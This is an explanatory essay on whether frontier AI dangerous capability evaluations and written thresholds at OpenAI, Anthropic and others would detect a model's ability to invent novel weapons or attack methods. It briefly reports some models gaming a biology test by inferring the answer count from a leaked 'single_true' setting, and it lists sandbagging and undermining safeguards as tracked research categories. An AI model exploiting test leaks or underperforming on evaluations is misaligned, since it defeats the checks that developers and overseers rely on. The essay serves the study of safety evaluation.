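# Do dangerous capability evaluations miss the ability to invent new methods?

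## What dangerous capability evaluations test and what counts as novelty

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could help cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, and often earlier, to decide what protections a model needs. Most of the tests measure what a model knows and how well it does things that skilled people can already do. It is much less clear whether they would detect the ability to invent a method that nobody has used before, partly because "new" can mean several things and partly because new answers are hard to grade.

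Dangerous capability evaluations are only a few years old. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) presented an early plan for them, which Google DeepMind had drawn up with several universities, companies and institutes. Developers would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it tends to use them harmfully. They would use both results to inform how they train, release, secure and report on the model. Shevlane acknowledged that the evaluations could miss some risks, such as those that depend heavily on social or political forces outside the model. "Novel" in the title describes risks that arrive with AI. The plan did not single out the narrower concern that a model could come up with novel ideas of its own.

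### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one complete process for turning test results into decisions. It starts with a threat model, a written account of who could cause a harm, by what general route, and what currently stops them. The company uses this to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. Because the threshold is written in ordinary words, staff build automated tests as proxies for it and give each test an "indicative threshold", a score which suggests that the model may have reached that level. They run the tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses (a helpful-only model), since refusals would hide what it can do.

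The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or weeks of probing by outside experts. Senior management then accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the new model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of two levels, and described the stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring it had introduced as a result.

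The automated stage is probably the weak point for detecting an ability like invention, because the advisory group may stop there if a model stays below the indicative thresholds. The group can still order a deep dive, which is slower and more open-ended and gives an expert a chance to notice something unexpected, but it needs a reason to do so.

A second filter applies earlier, when OpenAI decides which capabilities to track closely. The risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An ability that is hard to measure is therefore less likely to be tracked. A risk is "net new" if the same actor could not have caused the harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. This condition concerns outcomes rather than invention, so harm done with an old method would qualify if the person using it could not have managed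 it before.

In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of the Gemini 1.5 models, a Google DeepMind researcher said that evaluations should trigger some time before a capability becomes exploitable, and called the link between the tests and the threat models "very rough". Testing has advanced a good deal since then, but evaluators still have to use scores as a proxy for harms that nobody can stage.

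### The main kinds of test

Developers use four main evaluation formats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers all four in its survey of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

- Question sets, or benchmarks, are quick to run and easy to compare across models, but they connect only indirectly to harm in the world.
- Agentic tasks give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work. A common type is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to get a hidden string of text out of a deliberately vulnerable computer system.
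- In expert red teaming, specialists play the part of an attacker, try to get dangerous help from the model, and judge what they get.
- An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Researchers divide participants into two groups, give one of them access, and compare the results.

Uplift trials come closest to answering the real question, but they are expensive. The Forum also points out that a well-run trial removes obstacles a real attacker would face, such as finding a laboratory or deciding what to attempt.

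A harmless hypothetical example shows how testers compare a score with an expert baseline. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can stand in for an experienced baker. Staff collect 40 accounts of failed loaves, each with a photograph and a cause that bakers agree on. Professionals who have not seen the answers identify the cause correctly in 22 cases on average, or 55%. Beginners with a search engine get 10 right, or 25%. Before testing the model, the developer sets the indicative threshold at 50%, slightly below the professionals' average, to leave a margin for error. The model gets 30 right, or 75%. With so few questions, that score is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way (twice the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40), but even the low end, 61%, is above the threshold.

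The developer would conclude that diagnosing a bad loaf no longer separates beginners from professionals, at least on paper, and would probably then run a trial with real beginners and real dough. The test would not show whether the model could devise a new way to leaven bread, because no question required one and the bakers who set the baseline were not doing it either. The Forum describes expert performance as a natural line for ruling out risk, and adds that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as abilities approach expert level. That assumption seems fair for known methods but is of little use for methods that the experts do not have.

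The industry knows about this issue. The Forum's example of an agreed bottleneck, a step that now holds attackers back, is ideation for new biological threats, which means coming up with candidate ideas for them. It also warns that testing models one at a time could miss an attacker who takes ideas from one model and practical details from another.

### What "new" can mean

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both original and effective, meaning useful or fitting for its purpose. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco (2026) show why both conditions are necessary with the examples of an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. Adding a score for originality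 (O) to a score for usefulness (U) would give both products a respectable total, so Kim and Runco multiply instead. With each score between 0 and 1, creativity is C = U^α × O^β, where the weights α and β add up to 1. With equal weights this is the square root of O × U, so the cinder-block aeroplane (O = 1, U = 0) scores 0, and a product with 0.5 on both counts scores 0.5.

A method can be "useful" here even if it is harmful. Philosophers have disputed whether a harmful invention can count as creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) includes Paisley Livingston's answer that a product need only be effective for its intended end, good or bad. This reading fits safety testing because the worry is about harmful methods that work.

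The philosopher Margaret Boden draws two further distinctions. One is about whom an idea is new to. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody has ever had it before. Suppose that Leibniz invented calculus first and Newton did not know it. Newton's calculus would then be P-creative but not H-creative, though inventing it would have taken the same mental ability. Machines have done the same on a smaller scale. By the late 1980s, researchers had written programs that worked out scientific generalisations people had first discovered centuries earlier.

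Both kinds of novelty matter to a safety tester. Defenders may never have seen anything like a method that is new to history. They have at least had the chance to prepare for a method that is new only to the model, but such a method shows that the model can reach dangerous ideas by its own reasoning, so keeping those ideas out of its training data may not be enough.

Boden's other distinction is about how new ideas arise.

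Combination means joining familiar ideas that people had not joined before, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration means finding things that the rules of an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", already allow. Transformation means changing one of those rules. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé then proposed that benzene was a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring the new field of aromatic chemistry that resulted.

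Boden admits that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She thinks the vast majority of original scientific work is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it. So an evaluation that looked only for transformations like Kekulé's would miss most of the ways new methods arise.

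### Why an answer key cannot mark a new answer

An answer key can list only answers that somebody has already thought of. The marker gives credit only if the model's answer is on the key, so an answer that is new to history scores zero, just as nonsense does.

Kim and Runco describe a scoring scheme for open-ended mathematical tasks. A program scores whether an answer satisfies the task's constraints, then scores its originality by comparing it with a collection of earlier solutions. An exact match gets zero for originality and, because the two scores are multiplied, zero overall, even though matching a known solution would earn full marks under an answer key.

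Tests with answer keys can still detect ideas that are new to the model but already known to people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some problems have correct solutions that people find only by thinking in original ways. Answers to these problems can be graded with a key, provided that the solution was not in the training data, which is hard to establish. On one security benchmark, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the software flaw that the test supplied and reached the goal through a different one. OpenAI found that the model had recalled the second flaw, which was already public, although the result looked like resourcefulness.

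An evaluation can avoid relying on an answer key by checking whether an answer works. An automatic check of this kind, called a verifier, can accept a solution that its designer never imagined. Capture-the-flag exercises have one built in, since the model either retrieves a hidden string or does not. But the scoring rules may still exclude new methods. OpenAI's tests of Astra included ExploitGym, a set of 869 software challenges in which an attempt counts only if the model retrieves the string and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. This rule is presumably meant to catch shortcuts, but it also means that a model gets no credit for finding a different flaw, even one that nobody knew about.

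Verifiers are harder to find in biology. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model designed DNA sequences and a second program predicted how strongly certain proteins would bind to them. Any sequence could score well, however unusual. But the scores relied on the second program's predictions, and OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model had improved at biology or was only mimicking that program's mistakes.

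Red teaming relies on human judges, who can assess answers that no answer key or program covers. But judges have trouble with the most original ideas. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden observes that when an idea transforms its field, even fellow scientists may find it difficult to see its value. Boden cites Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for holding that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Dangerous ideas are also hard to judge because the conclusive way to find out whether a new weapon would work is to make it. Testers must instead use proxy evaluations, which are harmless tasks that call on a similar ability.

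### What would settle the question

The argument that evaluations miss inventiveness is that testers base their questions on known methods and set passing scores by what experts can already do, so an unusually inventive model might have no chance to show its inventiveness. If its other scores were modest, nobody might order the open-ended testing that would reveal it. Missing it would matter because defenders prepare for methods they have already seen.

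However, inventing a dangerous method takes a great deal of technical knowledge and skill, so a model should reach existing warning thresholds before it can do so. Companies already mention novel threats in their strictest thresholds. In cybersecurity, testers have also looked for invention and found it. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas of their own, and it discovered previously unknown flaws in both. Another argument is that new ideas would add little to the danger, because known methods are already harmful enough and would-be attackers mostly lack the means to carry them out.

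Choosing between these positions comes down to four questions of fact:

1. Do the written thresholds name novelty?
2. Do the tests measure it?
3. Is inventiveness separate from knowledge and skill?
4. Does severe harm depend on new methods?

If the ability to invent new methods rises with knowledge, a test of knowledge serves as a rough warning of that ability even where nobody measures it directly. If severe harm seldom requires a new method, the tests could miss this ability without much consequence. The answer may also differ by field, since a program can check a software exploit in seconds, while testing a biological idea may take months in a laboratory or require an experiment that nobody should run.

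## What the written thresholds say about novel threats

Developers mention novelty in their thresholds, mostly at the highest levels for weapons and cyberattacks. But "novel" usually describes the resulting weapon or attack, and a model could often reach the same level without inventing anything.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI divides its capability thresholds into High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI's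 guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control's category for agents that kill many people and spread easily. It also reaches Critical if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. Regulated threats include known agents, so a model could reach Critical through its autonomy alone.

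The cybersecurity threshold can also be met in either of two ways. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish, given only a general goal. Only the second clearly requires a new way of attacking, because a model could find thousands of zero-days with techniques that security researchers have used for years. So when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the label alone did not show how inventive the model was.

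OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, also includes novelty one level lower. Its Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording for biology and cybersecurity. Tier 2, which matches High, includes "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws among its cybersecurity examples. OpenAI seems to expect some invention in cybersecurity before a model reaches the top level. The biology examples mention new agents and pathways only at Tier 3.

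The wording is less clear about a new method that leads to an old threat. Suppose a model found an original way past an obstacle that now stops people from making a known agent. If the model could pass the method on to novices, it would be High, because they would be creating a known threat. If only experts could use the method, the model would fit neither level, unless "threat vector" covers the method as well as the weapon. OpenAI does not define the term. The advisory group would probably use its judgement, with little guidance from the text.

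### What "plausible" and "measurable" leave out

These levels exist only in the areas OpenAI has decided to track: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Three of its five criteria for tracking an area concern the harm itself, and an unprecedented threat could meet all three. The other two, plausibility and measurability, depend on what people already understand. A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.

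OpenAI applies its criteria, including the plausibility test, to whole areas of capability rather than to individual threats. If it tested threats one at a time, it would exclude every threat that nobody has conceived, because nobody could trace the pathway. Biology qualifies because people can trace a pathway through known pathogens, and the Critical threshold then covers new pathogens without anyone having to imagine them first. The test still excludes unconceived threats outside every tracked area, such as a way of doing great damage through a technology that nobody now regards as dangerous.

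Tests of known threats may be enough for biology as a whole to meet the measurability criterion. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the criterion without having a good measure for the part of the Critical threshold that concerns new threats. But a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything, and a company that tracked every imaginable danger would have less time for those it can test.

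OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These "Research Categories" include abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and abilities that could undermine existing safeguards. There are five of them:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, or underperforming in tests
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
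- nuclear and radiological threats

The ability to invent new methods seems to belong on OpenAI's list, since it is hard to measure and could make several tracked risks worse. It could have its own entry even if it is only an ingredient of other threats, because OpenAI lists long-range autonomy separately, and that is an ingredient too. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to take enough steps without human direction to carry out a High threat, such as a cyberattack.

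### Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes between known and new weapons more explicitly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones, often called CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having this ability, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, so CB-2 is now the more relevant threshold.

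Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. Under version 3.1 of the policy, from April, a model crossed this threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make or obtain and use weapons whose potential damages were "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The word "novel" appeared in the threshold's title but not in its definition. CB-2 differed from CB-1 in the kind of attacker and the amount of damage. Read literally, the old definition excluded a completely new weapon that could do only as much damage as COVID-19, but included a known weapon that could do far more.

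Version 3.3 replaced this with a comparison to human experts. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Such a model would let a well-resourced team get from designing an agent to deploying it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

The latest version, 3.4 of July 2026, keeps this wording and adds figures in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The specialists might number in the hundreds. The damage must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, which is a lower threshold than "far beyond".

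In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) explained that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company called the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It also argued that its past reasons for thinking that models had not crossed the old threshold would hold for the new one. The passage appears in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas notes that the assessment was Anthropic's own and that outside reviewers might disagree.

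The old reasons would still hold if they rested on evidence that the model performed poorly compared with real experts, because that evidence applies under either definition. Showing only that the model could not help anyone cause something far worse than COVID-19 would not be enough, since it might still help cause something as bad as the pandemic itself.

There is a fairly strong case that the new threshold is clearer. Testers can compare a model's work with a specialist's, whereas they cannot establish whether an imaginary weapon would be worse than a pandemic. The definition now describes the team, its budget and the world without the model, so two evaluators are more likely to agree. It also mentions novel development, which the old definition did not.

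The opposite reading is that Anthropic has gone back to testing for expertise instead of novelty, because a tester now has to ask whether the model can do what a few hundred people can do. A model that regularly proposed ideas none of those people would have had, but had much worse practical judgement, would probably fail as a substitute for any of them. It might still be dangerous in the hands of a team that could supply the missing judgement in some other way. A steady, knowledgeable but unoriginal model might look like a good substitute if the testers gave it only familiar problems.

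This objection is only partly right. A team developing something new would recruit a leading specialist partly for their ideas, so a faithful test of whether a model can substitute for that specialist has to cover ideas as well. Anthropic's evaluators seem to have understood it this way. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* attributes most of the finding that this model had not crossed CB-2 to failures in strategic judgement, expert-level ideation and well-calibrated technical guidance. The evaluators considered ideation, but they judged it by an expert's standard. The revised threshold is easier to apply, and it gives testers no particular reason to look for ideas that experts would not have.

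Anthropic plans for surprise in its response. At CB-2, it intends to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying specific pathways, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats early. Preparing defenders makes sense if a new weapon is dangerous mainly because nobody has planned for it, but it works only for pathways that Anthropic's staff think of.

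### How other companies describe novel cyberattacks

Cybersecurity allows a wider comparison because more companies have written thresholds for it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the wording from the main published frameworks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They found that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all referred in some way to developing novel strategies, though the companies do not all mean the same thing by it.

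| Company | What has to be new | What else would reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A strategy that the model devises and carries out itself | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many critical systems |
| Microsoft (Critical) | A strategy that a well-resourced expert develops with the model | Meaningful help for low-skilled attackers in exploiting major flaws |
| Amazon (Critical) | High-value flaws, which a moderately skilled attacker finds and exploits automatically | No alternative |
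| Meta | Critical flaws, which the model exploits before defenders can find and fix them | An automated break-in to a well-protected company network, or widespread fraud |
| Google DeepMind (level 1) | Nothing | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

The wording in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats old and new methods alike, because it considers how much expected harm a model adds, regardless of the method. This has the advantage that evaluators don't have to decide what counts as novel. But they still have to estimate the harm, and when a method is new, they have no record of past attacks to go on.

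Jackson and colleagues quote Anthropic's wording about discovering "novel zero-day exploit chains" from version 2.2 of its policy. The list of thresholds in version 3.4 does not include cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues also point to a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose levels of cyber risk depend partly on novelty, along with persistence and the extent of automation.

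None of the wordings in their comparison defines "novel". Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for relying on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and "novel" deserves the same criticism. A strategy might be missing from every public report and still be familiar to an intelligence agency. A model might also work out by itself a strategy that security staff have known for years. The strategy would be new only to the model, and it is unclear whether any of these companies would count it as novel.

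### AI research thresholds measure pace

The same companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research measure speed, although originality might be expected to matter most here. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. One is to cause a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The other, the leading indicator, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Such an agent would presumably have original ideas, but the threshold does not require them.

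Anthropic would consider its own threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities began to improve at twice the usual rate and automation was a plausible cause. In its example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year.

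A threshold based on the pace of AI progress can detect inventiveness without defining it. If a model's original ideas make progress much faster, the threshold captures the effect, whether it came from one major idea or many small ones. But it also captures the effect of unoriginal work done very quickly, and it can miss originality. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a case in which AI contributed a great deal but other factors slowed progress by the same amount, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The threshold could therefore miss important discoveries that a model made during such a period.

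Measuring pace would be a poor way to monitor weapons development, because evaluators would have to wait for progress to speed up. Anthropic's threshold includes weapons development, energy and robotics among the fields where automated research could threaten international security. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under this threshold, reasoning that it probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess.

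### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

All of these thresholds apply only within fields chosen in advance. A developer would have to notice a threat from outside those fields in some other way, and few companies have committed to looking for one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

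One criterion was whether a company commits to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, such as red teaming without a fixed list of things to find. Every company scored between 0 and 10%, where 10% means that the company barely acknowledges the point. Amazon and the technology company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company explicitly said that it aimed to discover risks nobody had identified before.

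The results were better for monitoring after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having an internal process to identify new kinds of risk. Meta's consists of periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops, though the company does not say how often it holds them. Meta also scored 75% for feeding new risks back into its assessments, and its policy allows for "entirely new risk domains". However, Stelling and colleagues point out that this process begins only when a model can enable someone to carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss dangerous abilities that fall short of that.

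Companies with low scores may still look for novel threats, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments and gave no credit for practices described elsewhere, such as the open-ended red teaming Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since completely rewritten. Their standard was deliberately demanding. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

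The criterion also concerns the search for new kinds of risk, which is different from testing whether a model can invent new methods. A company could do well on one and neglect the other. The two overlap when a model invents something dangerous in a field nobody is watching, because a test built around known risks would probably miss it.

Regulation may put some pressure on companies to address novel threats. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet set criteria. OpenAI's framework for the Code covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes the weapons risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious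 actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. A new weapon would count under the second part because of its effect, whether or not anyone called it novel. The document also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so it could cover new threats that are too small for the Preparedness Framework.

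### Novelty as one factor in a cyber threshold

By contrast, Jackson and colleagues think that companies focus too much on novel threats in their cyber thresholds, which may distract them from the way AI is gradually improving ordinary attacks. Their case study is phishing, one of the most familiar attacks. They still list help with "novel attack creation" among the useful elements of a threshold, along with changes in attackers' methods and gains in efficiency.

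They define this element broadly, as attack strategies that are new or sophisticated and that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective. Because of the "or", a model could qualify with a sophisticated version of an old attack. The definition also relies on a skilled attacker's judgement, which is awkward because experts can fail to see the value of the most original ideas. The sample threshold that Jackson and colleagues then propose does not mention novelty. It concerns whether models change attackers' methods so much that defences fall behind, or in a way that amounts to a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat.

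Jackson and colleagues also recommend combining such elements in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable has a probability that depends on the ones leading into it. Most thresholds are yes-or-no, but these networks give probabilities, which change throughout the network when new evidence arrives. The networks can combine test results with expert opinion and reports of real attacks, which helps when data are scarce.

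A network with two variables and invented numbers shows how novelty could enter. Let N mean that a model can create novel attacks, and let S mean that attackers' methods shift faster than defences can adapt. Suppose experts put the probability of N at 20%. They think S has a 50% chance if N is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The starting probability of S is then

P(S) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

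Now the model solves an open-ended hacking exercise. The experts believe that a model able to create novel attacks would solve it 60% of the time, and any other model 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of N becomes

P(N | solved) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If the exercise is evidence about S only through N, the probability of S rises to about 27%. A developer could set its threshold at some probability of S and track the model's approach to it without ever having to declare whether the model is inventive.

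The calculation depends on the gap between 60% and 20%. If the exercise rewarded only known techniques, so that inventive and uninventive models solved it equally often, the probability of N would stay at 20% and that of S at 18%, however well the model did. Jackson and colleagues call capture-the-flag exercises "invaluable" for judging whether a model can create novel or expert attacks. That is plausible for exercises that accept any working solution, but much less plausible for those that give credit only for exploiting the intended flaw.

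## How companies test for novel threats

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed "creative ideation" and the design of new pathogens among the bottlenecks keeping its models below the Critical level in biology. It then judged the model on four tests of design. In each one, the model predicts the outcome of laboratory work that scientists have already done, and none of the tests requires it to come up with an idea.

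### Predicting laboratory results

In all four tests, the model gets some of the data from an experiment, often along with programming tools, and predicts the data that the testers held back. Three of the tests use unpublished measurements, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also ran those three tests on a helpful-only version of Astra.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
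|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | R² | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily some bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA evolve together | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

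A rank correlation compares the order a model predicts with the true order. Suppose a model ranks five loaves by how well they will rise, but swaps first with second and fourth with fifth. Four loaves are then one place out, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average every time.

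In the evolution test, the model spreads probability over every mutation that could appear, and its score gets worse as it gives less probability to the ones that do. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra would have to give a typical observed mutation about 24 times as much probability as it does now to reach the threshold (e^(12.58 − 9.40) ≈ 24).

Astra missed all four thresholds, most of them by a wide margin. On two of the tests, it scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529 on the gene-therapy virus and 0.43 on the coronaviruses.

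The thresholds themselves are harder to interpret. For its tests of High ability, OpenAI could base thresholds on human performance. In one trial, 36 virologists answered questions about failed experiments and got 22% right on average. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the lowest score among the top fifth of them. Astra scored 56%. For the Critical tests, OpenAI relied mostly on opinion. It set three of the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with a statistical baseline as an extra guide for the evolution test. It set the threshold for the gene-therapy virus using advice from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary and says the three it has just introduced are difficult to set.

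The experts' opinions affected the result only for the gene-therapy virus, where Astra would have crossed the threshold if they had preferred 0.50 instead of 0.60. The same change for the human protein would have made no difference.

### What a low score rules out

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology because Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. For the protein test, OpenAI reasoned that the task is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a model that does badly at it probably has limited Critical abilities too.

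That is reasonable if inventing something dangerous depends on this kind of prediction. It often would, since anyone with a candidate design needs to know whether it will work. But OpenAI justifies three of the four tests by saying that good predictions could save researchers trial and error or help them choose experiments. A team with a laboratory, money and time could tolerate more trial and error. It might also get its predictions from specialised software and its ideas from a general model, which is close to the Frontier Model Forum's worry about attackers who combine models. Low scores are decent evidence that Astra would be a poor designer by itself, but much weaker evidence that it lacks ideas worth trying.

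A high score would also be ambiguous. The testers accept any method of prediction, so a model could earn a high score for accuracy by inventing a better method or by carefully applying standard statistics, and the testers couldn't tell from the score which it had done.

In a DNA-design test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra produced designs and competed with a freely available program across 550 tasks. It won about 62 times, or 11%. The threshold was 90%, which OpenAI had based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. OpenAI now prefers tests based on real laboratory data. This is sensible, but laboratory data exist only for things that somebody has already made. Like a test with an answer key, a test that relies on a fixed set of such data cannot score a design that nobody has made before.

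OpenAI retired a protein-binding test at the same time. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which ones bound to a target, without being told that exactly one always did. Astra scored 0%, against a threshold of 30%. Staff who read the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A model that knew there was one answer and guessed would be right 20% of the time, so the leak could have raised a score from zero to two thirds of the threshold without any knowledge of biology.

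Some evidence from outside the company suggests that design ability is growing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two versions of Astra before release. According to OpenAI's account, they were the first models SecureBio had tested that generated "designable" proteins within the time and computing limits of its design task. Yet Astra had scarcely improved on two of OpenAI's prediction tests. The design result may only show that Astra works faster or handles scientific software better, since a protein can be designable without being based on a new idea. Still, the results suggest that prediction and design don't necessarily improve together.

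### Grading the novelty of a method

OpenAI came closer to testing invention in November 2026 with its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, which requires the model to develop and implement a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. The tasks cover enzymes, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts held-out results and separately grades the novelty of the approach.

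The developer's stated reason is that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threat-relevant research that is "hard to anticipate". This is very close to the concern that knowledge tests miss inventiveness.

The design addresses much of the grading problem. It checks predictions against held-out results, so a strange method gets full marks for accuracy if its predictions are right. A separate grade for novelty distinguishes that method from a familiar one that predicts equally well. Together, the two grades cover originality and effectiveness, which make up the standard definition of creativity.

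Kim and Runco would multiply the two scores for each product. Keeping the scores separate preserves more information, but only if the developer also checks how many methods score well on both. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. Thirty of its methods beat the best existing one, and the graders call 20 of the 100 new. The number of methods that are both new and better could then be anywhere from zero to 20. It would be zero if the model did well only when it adapted a known technique. This overlap is the number that matters for a safety decision. Even it could be misleading if the new methods were all variations on one idea, since language models tend to repeat themselves on open questions.

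The choice of grader also affects which methods are judged new. A specialist might call a method new because its precedent is in a field they have never worked in. A language model would have been trained on text from more fields, but it could judge a familiar idea to be new because it is described in an unusual way. Graders also have to decide whether a method counts as new if it already appears in a paper but the model being tested worked it out independently. For safety purposes it probably should, since it would be new to that model.

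OpenAI says it wants to measure a model's "propensity" to produce methods that are both accurate and novel. Propensity differs from ability, because a model may choose a dependable method to score well on accuracy even when it could have invented another. Testers could check for this by running the tasks twice, once telling the model to get the best result and once telling it to avoid every published approach. If the novelty grade rose sharply and accuracy did not fall, the ordinary test would be underestimating the model's ability to invent methods.

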